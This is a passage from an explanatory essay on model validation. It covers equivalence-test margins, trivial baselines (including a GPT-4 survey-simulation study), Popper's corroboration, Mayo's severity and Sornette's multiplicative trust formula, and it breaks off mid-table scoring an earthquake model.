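The main objection to equivalence testing is that statistics cannot determine the margin, so someone has to choose it. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) notes that testers need knowledge of the subject both to formulate the hypotheses and to set the threshold for acceptance. Paul and colleagues suggest a margin of 25% for their tree equations, "or whichever threshold is deemed acceptable". A modeller who chooses the margin after seeing the data can pick one that the model meets. Statisticians therefore generally expect researchers to fix the margin before observing any data, as *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains.

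Pawel and colleagues had to choose their margin afterwards, which they acknowledge is controversial, so they checked how much the choice mattered. For any margin up to one standard deviation, fewer than half of the 15 pairs passed. To get back to 11 passes, they would have needed a margin of more than two standard deviations, which they consider unrealistic. Their conclusion therefore does not depend much on the exact margin, and other testers could usefully report the same check.

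A margin fixed in advance may still not suit the model's use. Bennington, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating buccal mass planar mechanics and anatomical features improves neuromechanical modeling*, tested a model of how a sea slug feeds. They required the model to pass both an ordinary test and an equivalence test, and set each margin at the smallest difference that their sample could rule out with 80% power. The margin was 0.92 standard deviations with 12 animals and 1.65 with five. They therefore allowed a larger error when they had less data, which brings back part of the problem that equivalence testing was meant to solve.

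For biting, measured in seven animals, the margin is about one second on a bite that lasts 4.4 seconds. The model's bite was within a few hundredths of a second of the animals' average, much closer than the margin required. But passing the test shows only that the model is right to within about a second.

Ordinary tests also have a tolerance, which weakens the objection that equivalence tests require judgement. In the example of the quantity predicted to be 100, the model could pass the ordinary test with an observed error of up to 9.8, 3.5 or 0.98, depending only on the number of measurements, and nobody chose those limits with the model's users in mind. An equivalence test requires the tester to state a margin, which others can then dispute.

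### When a trivial model would also pass

Even a sensible margin can be too easy to meet. The National Research Council compares two ways of forecasting the next day's highest temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Official forecasts, which use computer models, are within 6 degrees Fahrenheit of the actual temperature 90% of the time. A forecast that tomorrow's high will be the same as today's is within 14 degrees just as often. If a user only needed forecasts to be within 15 degrees 90% of the time, both methods would pass, so the official forecasts' success would not be evidence that the computer models had contributed anything.

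Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, found this problem in research that uses language models to simulate survey participants. Other researchers had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the results of survey experiments, in which different groups see different material before answering. Shao and colleagues compared 156 of the predicted effects with the real ones, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58. On 42 of those, always predicting no effect would also have passed, because the real effect was small and precisely measured. A simulation that ignored the material, but whose predictions were as noisy as GPT-4's, would pass on about 61 on average.

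The number of passes was therefore no evidence that GPT-4 had responded to the material. The better evidence came from the 16 effects on which GPT-4 passed and the no-effect forecast failed, since a simulation that ignored the material would be expected to produce fewer than two such passes. Shao and colleagues point out that testers can use the human data to work out, before running any simulation, whether the no-effect forecast will pass. They can then concentrate on the cases where it will fail, because a pass there would be evidence for the model.

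All of these tests concern single quantities or averages, but users often want a model's error to stay within the margin across a range of conditions. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves a limit on testing this in medical and social research, where scientists use randomised trials to check estimates from data collected without randomisation. The difference between the trial results and those estimates may vary from one kind of person to another. If there are no restrictions on how it varies, no equivalence test can confirm that it stays within given bounds for everyone. A test at the 5% level would pass a good set of estimates at most 5% of the time, no more often than it might pass a bad one.

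The error could be small almost everywhere but very large for a group so narrow that the sample would probably miss it. Researchers can still show that the bounds fail in some cases if the error is large where they have data. To confirm that the bounds hold, they have to assume something about how quickly the error can change from one case to the next. Similarly, when testing a model of a physical system, measurements at a few settings can support a claim about the settings in between only if the tester has some reason to think that the error does not change abruptly between them.

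## Corroboration and severity: two accounts of surviving a test

The odds factor measures how far a passed test raises the probability that a model is acceptable. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) thought it was a mistake to judge scientific theories by their probability. He held that nobody can verify a theory and that no number of passed tests can make one probable. A theory that survives a serious attempt to refute it instead gains what Popper called corroboration.

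### A report on past performance

Corroboration is an assessment of how well a hypothesis has stood up to tests so far, given how severe those tests were. Agreement with the evidence isn't enough, since rival theories can agree with it too. Counting successes doesn't help much either. People have seen many black crows, but Popper considered the hypothesis that all crows are black less well corroborated than the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, which had faced more severe tests. Fortune tellers gain no corroboration when their predictions come true, because the predictions are so vague that they probably would have anyway.

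Popper used a die to show that support and probability are different. Suppose we learn that the next throw will be an even number. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of not rolling a six falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The information therefore supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable. Popper added that scientists want informative theories more than probable ones, since the easiest way to be probably right is to say very little. Informative theories rule out more and so run a greater risk of being wrong.

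### The formula

Popper first thought that nobody could calculate a degree of corroboration, but later proposed several formulas. One of the simplest, in modern notation, is:

C(h, e) = [P(e|h) − P(e)] / [P(e|h) + P(e) − P(h and e)]

Here h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence. P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, P(e) is its probability when we don't assume the hypothesis, and P(h and e) is the probability that both are true. The result is −1 if the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, 0 if the evidence is irrelevant, and never more than 1.

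Suppose a fair die is rolled. For the hypothesis "six" and the evidence "even", P(e|h) is 1, P(e) is 1/2 and P(h and e) is 1/6, so the degree of corroboration is (1 − 1/2) / (1 + 1/2 − 1/6), or 3/8. For "not six" it is about −0.18, even though "not six" is more probable. More surprising evidence gives a higher score. "Six" scores 4/7 if we learn that the number is above four, but 1/10 if we learn only that it isn't a two.

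The formula also gives a model a higher score for passing a strong test than a weak one. Suppose a tester thinks a model and its only rival are equally probable. Passing a test with a 5% significance level and 80% power gives the model a score of about 0.36. The airless model of the bowling ball scores about 0.01 against the version with air resistance when it passes a test on a single drop.

Popper also worked out the score for a universal law that has passed n severe tests. If every possible number of successes was equally probable beforehand, the score is n/(n + 2), which is 0.33 after one test, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after 100. Popper thought the law's probability stays at zero, because a universal law covers an unlimited number of cases. But in ordinary probability theory, P(e|h) is undefined when h has zero probability, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Popper devised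 new axioms to avoid this. *Popper’s measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that the measure is still inapplicable if universal laws have zero probability. The problem is less serious for model validation, where the hypothesis is usually that a model is accurate enough for a limited use, which need not have zero probability.

Popper counted the score as a degree of corroboration only if the evidence came from sincere attempts to overthrow the hypothesis. The formula can't express this condition, but without it a modeller could select favourable results and calculate a high score from them.

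### Bold hypotheses and low scores

Popper wanted bold, informative hypotheses to be capable of the highest corroboration. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, shows that the formula tends to give such hypotheses lower scores. Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses is true, and their probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two each give the evidence a probability of 0.9, and the third gives it 0.3, so the overall probability of the evidence is 0.66. The first hypothesis scores 0.20 and the second 0.17. The second scores lower even though it predicted the evidence equally well and is less probable, which Popper would call more informative.

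Sprenger proves that replacing the formula would not help. The first proof covers every measure that depends only on P(e|h), P(e) and P(h). It also requires that, when two hypotheses can't both be true, one is better corroborated than the other if it predicts the evidence at least as well, its denial predicts the evidence no better than the other's denial, and at least one of these comparisons is not a tie.

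In the example, the first two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, so the result depends on how probable the evidence is if each is false. That probability is 0.5 if the first is false and 0.6 if the second is false. The second figure is higher because the first hypothesis, which predicts the evidence well and has a larger share of the probability, is still possible. The requirement therefore favours the first hypothesis. Whenever two such hypotheses predict the evidence equally well and better than average, it favours the more probable one. No measure that meets the requirement can rate the less probable hypothesis equal or higher in any such case.

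The second proof replaces that requirement with two others. Adding irrelevant data to the evidence should not change a hypothesis's score, and adding an irrelevant claim to the hypothesis should not raise the hypothesis's score. For example, an experiment that supports the wave theory of light should not give a higher score to the wave theory combined with the claim that the chicken came before the egg than to the wave theory alone.

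Irrelevant data reduce P(e|h) and P(e) by the same factor. If such data leave the corroboration score unchanged, the score can depend only on the ratio of these two probabilities and on P(h). Sprenger can then convert any case into one with the same score where the hypothesis guarantees the evidence. In such a case, adding an irrelevant claim to the hypothesis can make it less probable without changing its predictions, and this addition must not raise the score. Lower probability can therefore never raise the score, contrary to what Popper wanted.

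A follower of Popper could reply that boldness should increase corroboration only when it leads to riskier predictions, as when "six" scored higher on more surprising evidence. Sprenger's comparisons hold the riskiness of the prediction fixed, and it isn't obvious that a bold hypothesis deserves extra credit for content that the test did not check. This reply keeps much of Popper's idea but gives up the claim that informativeness in itself increases corroboration.

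Sprenger prefers to give up the assumption that the score depends on only three probabilities, and suggests comparing a hypothesis with specific alternatives. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time, our assessment of the hypothesis that it is fair should not depend on how well the data fit a coin that almost always lands heads. This approach suits model validation, where testers usually care about errors of a particular size.

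### Why rely on a well-tested theory?

The degree of corroboration measures a theory's past performance, but Popper wrote that it "could not be used to predict future performance". Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, objects that corroboration then gives us no reason to rely on a well-tested theory when we have to act.

Observations describe only the past and present, so we have to combine them with a theory to predict anything. But infinitely many theories fit everything observed so far, and they disagree about what will happen next. Popper advises choosing the best-corroborated theory. Salmon argues that if corroboration has no bearing on future performance, we have no more reason to follow this advice than to choose in any other way.

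Salmon accepts that corroboration might still guide researchers who are looking for good explanations. They can learn from a false prediction, but someone who bets on a prediction needs it to be true. Salmon gives the example of a physicist on an aeroplane who won a bet that a child's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated.

The philosopher John Watkins replied that someone who must choose between two theories should choose the better corroborated one, because they have "nothing else to go on". Salmon points out that the person could also toss a coin, or pick the theory that takes fewer letters to write down. Watkins presumably meant that no other basis for the choice is rational, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which he needed to show.

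Popper replied that we should not rely on any theory, but that it is rational to prefer the best tested, because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answers that the same could be said of fortune cookies if no method of prediction were better than any other. Popper also argued that practical proposals that ignore the best-tested theories will not survive criticism. But the critics would be using those same theories to predict what will happen, so we still need a reason to trust the theories about the future.

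Popper's followers have taken two views of theories that survive tests. Musgrave, in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction*, rejects the assumption that it is reasonable to believe only what we can justify, so believing a theory that has survived criticism can be reasonable even though its survival does not justify the theory itself. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, thinks that Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory contradicts the rest of his philosophy, because it makes sense only if well-tested theories will continue to succeed. Frederick concludes that it is rational either to act on the best-tested theory or to act against it. For example, Galileo acted against the best optical theory of his time when he built a telescope, and Edison made an electric light that scientists had thought impossible.

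Frederick's position is consistent, but it is little help to most users of models. Galileo and Edison were trying things out, and a failure would have done them little harm. An engineer deciding whether a dam will hold wants to know which model is more likely to be right, and Frederick's answer permits either choice. Musgrave's position is better advice for the engineer, but it doesn't explain why a model that has survived criticism should be a better guide to whether the dam will hold than a coin toss. Schramm's *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’* argues that Popper's approach either fails to solve the problem or becomes a form of induction, drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones.

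Salmon's objection therefore seems to succeed. To predict from a good test record, we have to assume that the new case resembles the tested ones in the ways that matter. Popper admitted believing in the regularity of nature, calling it "a faith which I share, and without which practical action is hardly conceivable". Salmon suspected that some such belief lay behind Popper's advice. If modellers make the assumption openly, they can ask whether it is plausible for their own system.

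### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo kept Popper's idea that only severe tests count, but defined severity by how good a test is at finding errors. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), and in later work with the econometrician Aris Spanos, Mayo argues that data support a claim only if they fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim passes the test.

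Like Popper, Mayo does not use severity to give hypotheses probabilities. It is a property of a test, its result and a particular claim.

In the example of the quantity that a model predicts to be 100, suppose the measurements average 101, so the observed error is 1. The tester wants to know whether the true value is less than 5 above the prediction. If not, the true error is at least 5. The tester considers an error of exactly 5, because a larger one would be easier to detect. The average of 32 measurements has a standard deviation of about 1.77. If the true error were 5, an observed error of 1 would be (5 − 1)/1.77, or about 2.26, standard deviations below the expected value, and the observed error would be larger than 1 about 99% of the time. The claim that the error is below 5 therefore passes with a severity of about 0.99.

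The severity is lower for more precise claims and for smaller samples:

| Claim about the true error | 4 measurements | 32 measurements | 400 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Below 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Below 3 | 0.66 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| Below 5 | 0.79 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

With four measurements, the model passes the ordinary significance test comfortably, but even the claim that the error is below 5 has a severity of only 0.79. If the error were 5, a result this good would occur about one time in five. With 32 measurements, the tester has good grounds for saying that the error is below 5, but not for saying that it is below 2.

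Power and severity are closely related. The tester calculates power before seeing the data, from the threshold for rejection, whereas severity depends on the actual result. With 32 measurements, the test has 81% power against an error of 5. If the model only just passes, the claim that its error is below 5 has roughly the same severity. For example, with an observed error of 3.4, that claim has a severity of 0.82, while the claim that the error is below 1 has a severity of only 0.09.

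Severity partly answers Salmon. If a model passes a severe test, we have reason to think a particular error is absent, because the test would probably have revealed it. But that reason holds only for the conditions tested, so dropping a bowling ball doesn't test a claim about softballs.

### Testing the assumptions too

The calculation also assumes that the measurements are independent and scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the 32 measurements come from eight sessions, and the four measurements in each session share the same error because the instrument was set up only once per session. The tester then has the equivalent of only eight independent measurements, and the severity of "below 5" falls from 0.99 to about 0.87, although the data look the same.

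In *Methodology in Practice* (2004), Mayo and Spanos test a model's assumptions separately, with a battery of checks aimed at different faults. One check might test for dependence by counting how often successive errors change sign, and others might test for a drifting average, a changing amount of scatter or a departure from the bell curve. They prefer to include checks that themselves rely on different assumptions. The sign-counting check, for example, does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, so it can still be reliable when they don't.

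In one of their examples, the number of pairs of shoes that Spanos's grandmother owned predicts the population of the United States almost perfectly. Checks on the assumptions reveal that the errors in different years are not independent, which makes the usual measures of fit worthless.

If each check would very probably have found the fault it tests for, and none does, the tester has good reason to think the assumptions hold closely enough for the severity calculation. Confidence in a model can grow in the same way, as testers rule out possible errors one by one. Mayo and Spanos do not combine the checks into a single score, and the argument is only as strong as its weakest check. If four checks each have 95% power but the check for dependence has 30%, that check will usually miss dependence, and passing the other four does little to make up for it.

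A larger battery of tests produces more false alarms, so a tester who finds a failure has to investigate it before concluding that the assumption being tested is wrong.

### Objections to severity

Bayesian statisticians, who use probabilities to express how strongly to believe a hypothesis, object that severity ignores how plausible a claim was before the test. The philosopher Colin Howson illustrated this with a test for a rare disease, where most people who test positive may be healthy even if the test is accurate. The same can happen with models. Suppose only 1 in 100 of the models a tester receives is correct and the rest are wrong by 5. The tester uses the equivalence test with 32 measurements, which passes 76% of correct models and 5% of those wrong by 5. Out of 10,000 models, 76 correct ones and 495 wrong ones pass. For every model that passes, the claim that its error is below 5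 has a severity of at least 0.95, but it is false for 87% of them.

Mayo replies that the proportion of good models in a group is a fact about the group, not evidence about the model being tested. Otherwise, identical results would count as good evidence for a model from one group and poor evidence for a model from another. This is a reasonable way to define evidence, and the odds factor likewise leaves out how plausible the model was before the test. But someone deciding whether to use one of the 571 models that passed would be foolish to ignore the 87%. Severity measures how thoroughly a test probed for an error, but users also need the background rate when it is known.

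Another Bayesian objection is that severity depends on results that never occurred. Suppose a model that is wrong by 5 fails the equivalence test with 32 measurements, and the tester takes 32 more and tests all 64 together. With this second chance, the model passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Mayo would therefore count a pass under this plan as less severe than one from a tester who had always intended to take 64. Most Bayesians would say that the same 64 measurements are the same evidence, whatever the tester intended. Mayo answers that a procedure is worse if it gives a bad model more chances to pass, and that anyone judging the result should take this into account. Neither side can refute the other, because they disagree about whether evidence depends on the data alone or also on how the tester obtained them. Mayo's rule is at least a useful safeguard for modellers who might keep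 testing until they get a pass.

Some critics also suspect that severity is a Bayesian probability under another name. If a Bayesian starts by treating every possible error as equally plausible, the probability after 32 measurements that the error is below 5 is 0.99, exactly the same as the severity. Mayo's defenders can reply that the two agree only in simple cases like this one, and differ when the tester has several chances to pass the model. Still, the agreement helps explain why severity often looks sensible, because in many simple problems it matches the answer of a Bayesian with no strong prior opinion.

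Severity is harder to calculate for a broad theory. A tester would need to know how probable a worse result would be if the theory were false, but a theory can be false in countless ways, including ways nobody has imagined. Mayo responds by testing smaller claims, each of which denies a specific error. Modellers can often do this by testing whether a prediction is wrong by more than a stated amount. They will still miss an error they never thought to look for, however severe their other tests were.

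## A formula for trust that grows and shrinks with each test

Mayo and Spanos rule out a model's possible errors one at a time, without combining the results into a score. In the shorter of their two 2007 papers, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sornette and colleagues represent trust in a model by a single number, V, which the tester multiplies by a new factor after every test. They think scientists already do something like this, usually without writing it down.

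### One round of testing

The tester first gives V a starting value, which is 1 for a new model. The choice hardly matters because only relative changes in V count. The tester then runs an experiment, computes the model's prediction for it, and compares the prediction with the measurements.

Next, the tester grades how well the model agrees with the data. The tester compares this grade, p, with a reference value, q, which represents how well "all the rest" of the possible models could do. Ideally both numbers come from a statistical test. If there isn't one, Sornette and colleagues suggest rough values for the ratio p/q: 0.1 for a poor fit, 1 for a marginally good fit and 10 for a good fit.

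The tester also rates the test's novelty, c, which is higher if the test examines something important that earlier tests missed. The suggested ratings are 1 for a marginally useful test, 10 for a substantially new one and 100 for an important new one. The fit and the novelty together determine the trust multiplier, F:

V after the test = V before the test × F(p, q; c)

The new V is the starting value for the next test. After ten tests, V has changed by the product of ten multipliers.

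### Three requirements

Sornette and colleagues list three properties F should have and then suggest formulas that have them, rather than deriving F from a theory.

The first is that F should be greater than 1 if p is greater than q, and otherwise no greater than 1, so trust rises only when the model does better than the reference. The second is that F should increase with p, so that a better fit earns more trust. The increase may level off, because people should not read too much into a fit that is already very good.

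The third property is that a novel test should change trust more than a routine test with the same fit, raising it more if the fit is good and lowering it more if the fit is poor.

### Two formulas

The simplest formula with these properties is:

F = (p/q)^c

When the novelty c is 1, trust changes by the ratio p/q. The change is larger for a higher c and smaller for a lower one. A large c would suit what Sornette and colleagues call critical tests, such as the observation during the 1919 solar eclipse that the sun's mass bends starlight, as general relativity predicted.

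This formula has no upper limit. With the suggested ratings, a good fit would multiply trust by 10 on a marginally useful test, by 10 billion on a substantially new one, and by 10^100 on an important one. Passing one important test would outweigh any realistic number of failures on less novel tests. Sornette and colleagues use their ratings only with their second formula, and someone using the first would need to keep the novelty rating c much closer to 1. The meaning of a rating therefore depends on the formula, since a number that has a modest effect in the second can have an enormous effect in the first.

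The second formula is:

F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that is 0 at 0 and rises towards 1 without reaching it. It is 0.76 at 1 and 0.96 at 2, so once p/q is above about 2, a better fit makes little difference. The formula gives these multipliers:

| Novelty rating | Poor fit (p/q = 0.1) | Marginal fit (p/q = 1) | Good fit (p/q = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
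| 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.0037 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 0.00042 | 1 | 2.91 |

Passing a test can multiply trust by at most 2.97, however good the fit and however novel the test. Sornette and colleagues chose the exponent 4 to set this limit at about 3. Losses have no similar limit, and a poor fit on an important new test cuts trust to about 0.0004 of its previous value.

The airless model of the falling ball can serve as an example, although it is not one of theirs. Suppose a tester drops a bowling ball 60 metres and times the fall at 3.57 seconds, while the model predicts 3.50. If the model were correct, measurement error would produce a gap at least this large about 48% of the time. This probability is the p-value. With q set at 5%, p/q is about 10. The tester gives this first test a novelty of 10, and V rises from 1 to 2.44.

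The tester then drops the ball from 50 metres. This test adds little new information, so its novelty is 1, and another reasonable fit raises V to 2.8. Finally, the tester drops a softball 100 metres. The model predicts 4.5 seconds, but the ball takes 5.4. With the usual measurement error of 0.1 seconds, p is practically zero. If the tester gives this test a novelty of 100, V falls below one ten-millionth.

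### Repeated experiments

Sornette and colleagues regard an exact repeat of an experiment as a way to enlarge the sample. The tester should multiply the two values of p/q and treat the product as one test. The first formula gives the same answer either way, because (p₁/q)^c × (p₂/q)^c = (p₁/q × p₂/q)^c.

Under the second formula, two good fits with a novelty of 10 would multiply trust by 5.9 if the tester counted them separately, but by only 2.44 if the tester merged them. A modeller could therefore gain extra trust by reporting one experiment as two.

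A formula with a ceiling cannot avoid this problem. If repeats must combine in this way, a ratio of 100 has to count as much as two ratios of 10, a ratio of 1,000 as much as three, and so on without limit. A tester who uses the second formula therefore has to notice repeats and merge them by hand. In their longer paper, Sornette and colleagues make an exception for a repeat that gives a surprisingly different result, which they count as a separate test because it has revealed something new about the experiment.

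### Rating the novelty

The novelty rating, c, should reflect how important a test is, how well it could reveal a flaw and how little it overlaps with earlier tests. Overlap matters because multiplying the factors assumes that the tests are independent. Sornette and colleagues have the tester lower c for overlapping tests instead of calculating how one depends on another. It isn't clear how a tester should combine the three qualities into one number when a test has only some of them. Dropping a ball of a different colour, for example, is a new test but an unimportant one. A decisive experiment is still important when repeated, but it overlaps with the first run.

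A tester also needs to understand the system fairly well to know which tests are novel. Sornette and colleagues admit that scientists often recognise the value of an observation only after a long period of learning, and that the novelty rating may become circular because it can depend on how the observation compares with the model. The softball deserves a high rating because it is light enough to expose the air resistance that the model leaves out. A tester who had never thought about air resistance might see it as just another ball and give the test a novelty of 1. The failure would then multiply trust by only 0.39 and leave V at 1.1, so the tester would trust the model more than at the start even though it had missed by almost nine standard deviations.

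The rating affects failures much more than passes. Raising it from 1 to 100 makes a good fit count about two and a half times as much, but it makes a poor fit more than 1,000 times as damaging. A modeller who sets the rating after seeing a poor fit can therefore largely decide whether the model survives. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that experts will disagree about ratings, and that the range of possible values for V grows geometrically with the number of tests. Their method requires setting the rating in advance, which they call a difficult step, but in their own examples they rated tests whose results they already knew. Writing down the rating before the experiment would remove the temptation to adjust it, as fixing the margin in advance does for an equivalence test.

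Sornette and colleagues hope that testers can eventually base the rating on more than opinion. They mention sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary a model's inputs to see which most affect its output. In another method, experts list the physical processes at work in a system and rank each by its importance and by how well scientists understand it. A test of an important but poorly understood process would then get a high rating. Sensitivity analysis would not have helped with the softball, though, since the model has no input for air resistance. The ranking would have helped only if one of the experts had thought of air resistance.

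Testers can also use a computer to search for unexpected behaviour. Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, argue that testers should try to refute a model by checking that it behaves sensibly for any reasonable inputs. Their method searches for as many different patterns as the model can produce. For a model of collective motion, it found all the known types of movement and did much better than three methods that chose the inputs in advance. The search can reveal behaviour that testers would not have thought to check, but someone still has to decide whether a strange pattern is a flaw or a real possibility.

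A test's distance from the calibration data also matters. Sancandi (2011), in *The Validation issue in Modeling and Simulation*, points out that the closer a validation experiment is to the calibration experiments, the more we expect the program to predict it correctly, and the less we learn about new situations when it does. The tester can often judge this distance without knowing what is wrong with the model, so it may be one of the easier parts of the rating to agree on.

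### Can successes make up for a failure?

Sornette and colleagues say their second formula treats gains and losses of trust differently. Failing one highly novel and significant test, they write, "cannot be compensated by the success of all the other tests combined". They compare this to a reputation, which takes a long time to build but can disappear after one mistake. In their example, an earthquake model failed to reproduce geological faults, and that failure multiplied trust in the model by 0.0004.

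But their formula lets successes make up for such a failure. This calculation is not in their papers, but it follows from the multipliers in the table. After a poor fit with a novelty of 100, seven good fits with the same novelty bring V back to 74% of its value before the failure, and an eighth brings it to more than twice that earlier value. Even good fits on tests with the lowest novelty rating would restore V, after 54 of them. With a different exponent, the model would still need eight good fits at a novelty of 100, because the exponent affects gains and losses in proportion.

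To offset a worse failure, with p/q close to zero, the model would need 17 of the best passes. The claim is strictly true only if the novelty is infinite and the fit is so bad that p is zero, because F is then zero and no later success can raise V.

The formula doesn't behave as they describe, which is probably a good thing. If p is a p-value and q is 5%, a correct model will get a ratio of 0.1 or less on one test in 200 by chance. Over 100 independent tests, it has a 39% chance of getting at least one ratio that low. If nothing could make up for a failure, many correct models would lose all trust through bad luck.

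Letting successes cancel a failure causes a different problem. Suppose the airless model failed badly on a softball and then did well on eight important tests with heavier balls. Its V could be higher than before the failure, but the model would still be wrong about softballs. A poor result may be due to chance, a faulty measurement or a flaw in the model, and the tester needs to find out which. Successes on other tests don't fix a flaw in the model. Anyone who wants to use it for softballs needs to know about that failure, which V alone may not show.

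### Passing tests that cannot find errors

The definitions of p and q are also unclear. Sornette and colleagues describe p variously as a likelihood, a grade on any suitable measure, and something proportional to the probability of the model given the data. They describe q as the likelihood that at least one other conceivable model is compatible with the data. Taken literally, q would almost always be close to 1, since someone can nearly always invent another model that fits.

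In practice, they suggest setting q at a confidence level such as 95% or 99%. But p cannot exceed 1, so with q at 0.95 no pass could raise trust by more than about 12%. They presumably mean the corresponding significance levels, 5% or 1%. This fits their benchmarks well, since with q at 5% a good fit has a p-value of 0.5 and a poor fit has one of 0.005.

If p is a p-value, however, the method can increase trust in a model after an uninformative test. The p-values of a correct model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them are above 0.5 and count as good fits. If the stopwatch is so erratic that its readings scatter by 10 seconds, a model whose prediction is wrong by half a second will get almost the same spread of p-values as a correct one, so the test has almost no power to distinguish them.

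By another calculation that is not in their papers, tests of this kind with a novelty of 10 would multiply trust by about 2 each time, on average. After ten tests, trust would typically have grown about 1,200-fold, whether the model was right or wrong. Yet the odds factor for passing a test of this kind is 1, so ten passes would leave the odds that the model is correct unchanged. The first formula is worse because trust would grow about sevenfold per test even with a novelty of 1.

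A better stopwatch reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the usual measurement error, one drop of a bowling ball still has only an 8% chance of rejecting the airless model. If ten similar tests each had a novelty of 10, trust in that model would typically grow about 350-fold, even though the model is false.

A p-value just above the threshold is a problem on strong tests too. In the earlier example, a model predicted that a quantity would be 100, and an average of 103.4 from 32 measurements just passed, although that average was more likely if the prediction was off by 5 than if it was exact. The p-value is about 0.054, so on a test with a novelty of 100 the second formula would raise trust by almost a fifth.

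The novelty rating, c, can prevent the first of these problems if the tester knows that a test is weak and rates it far below 1, the lowest suggested rating. As c approaches zero, the second formula's multiplier approaches 1 for any result, which is right for a test with no power. Sornette and colleagues define novelty partly by a test's ability to reveal flaws, so they could fairly say that a test with a useless stopwatch has none. But if each such test were rated 1, ten of them would still typically triple the trust.

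At that point it would be simpler to calculate the power. If p were the chance that an acceptable model passes the test, and q the chance that a model with a stated error passes, the first formula with a novelty of 1 would give exactly the odds factor of a pass. But the tester would have to say which error the test should detect, which Sornette and colleagues want to avoid because they mean to judge a model without naming a rival. As a result, the strength of a test becomes a matter of opinion, even though statisticians can often calculate it.

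### A number for making decisions

V can rise far above 1, so it is not a probability. Sornette and colleagues also warn against treating it as a probability in another form, mainly because they think Bayes' rule needs a second model for comparison. They see validation as a problem of deciding when someone would be willing to bet that the program will work, perhaps with their job or other people's lives at stake. They call V the "potential value" of our trust, or the model's utility, and say how high it needs to be is subjective and depends on the use.

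This is right about the purpose of validation, and it fits Van Horn's view that the confidence a user needs depends on the stakes. But V alone isn't enough for an engineer to decide whether to use a model. In economics, utility measures how good or bad an outcome would be for someone, whereas V is the same for every user who grades the same tests in the same way. It doesn't change if a wrong prediction would destroy a dam rather than waste an afternoon. The stakes affect the decision only when each user chooses how high V must be.

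To choose sensibly, users need to know roughly how often models with a given V turn out to be adequate. Suppose an engineer would lose 20 times as much by relying on a bad model as they would gain by relying on a good one. The engineer should use the model only if the probability that it is adequate is above 20/21, or about 95%. Someone who would lose only twice as much as they might gain needs a probability above 67%. If a V of 7 meant odds of 7 to 1, the probability would be 87.5%, so the second person should use the model and the engineer should not. But V does not represent odds, so neither of them can tell from it whether to use the model.

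Sornette and colleagues interpret such values inconsistently. They call a V of 7 "a clear validation signal" for a model of financial markets, but only close to convincing for a model of sunlight passing through clouds. They consider 6.5 insufficient for a program that simulates shock waves in gases. Different uses could justify different thresholds, but Sornette and colleagues do not state the thresholds or explain how the stakes differ.

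The exponent of 4 in the second formula makes any fixed threshold even more doubtful. With an exponent of 2, the same tests would give a V of 2.6 instead of 7, and with an exponent of 8 they would give 49. All three versions have the required properties and rank models in the same order. The number 7 means little on its own, though a higher V can show that one model did better than another on the same tests with the same ratings.

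Researchers could give V a clearer meaning by scoring many models and recording how each performed afterwards. If nine in ten models with a V of about 7 later worked well in a certain kind of use, an engineer could rely on that figure for similar models. Sornette and colleagues look instead at how many models survive testing. They conjecture that the share whose V is still at or above its starting value after n tests falls roughly as 1/n^τ. Their five examples give a τ of about 0.85, though they admit that the sample is tiny. At that rate, the share would fall by a little under half between the third test and the sixth. Users most need to know how well the surviving models perform when someone relies on them, which the share of survivors doesn't measure.

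Even a well-calibrated V would be only one factor in a decision. Sancandi calls trust in a prediction an essential component of any decision but says that strategic, political, social and historical circumstances also matter. An official might reasonably evacuate a town after a warning from a flood model with a low V, because ignoring a correct warning would be much worse than evacuating unnecessarily.

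## Five models scored test by test

Sornette and colleagues applied their second formula to quantum mechanics and to four models from their own research, which describe earthquakes, market prices, sunlight in cloudy air and gases struck by a shock wave. Each model started with a trust score, V, of 1. For three of the four research models, V rose to about 7 or higher before further tests brought it far below 1.

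### A sand-pile model of earthquakes

The Olami–Feder–Christensen model, named after the three physicists who published it in 1992, treats the earth's crust as a grid of cells under slowly rising stress. When the stress in a cell passes a threshold, the cell slips and transfers part of its stress to its neighbours. The neighbours may then slip too, and the resulting avalanche of slips represents an earthquake. Physicists call this a sand-pile model because adding grains to a pile of sand causes avalanches in a similar way.

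Sornette and colleagues compared the model with seven properties of real earthquakes. They treated the second and third properties in the table as two parts of one test, but gave each its own multiplier.

| Property of real earthquakes | Novelty | Fit | Multiplier | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion | 10 | Perfect | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Foreshocks and aftershocks cluster around main shocks | 100 | Good | 2.9 | 7.0 |
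| Foreshocks build up and aftershocks die away at certain rates | 1 | Poor | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| Larger main shocks have more aftershocks | 10 | Good | 2.4 | 7.9 |
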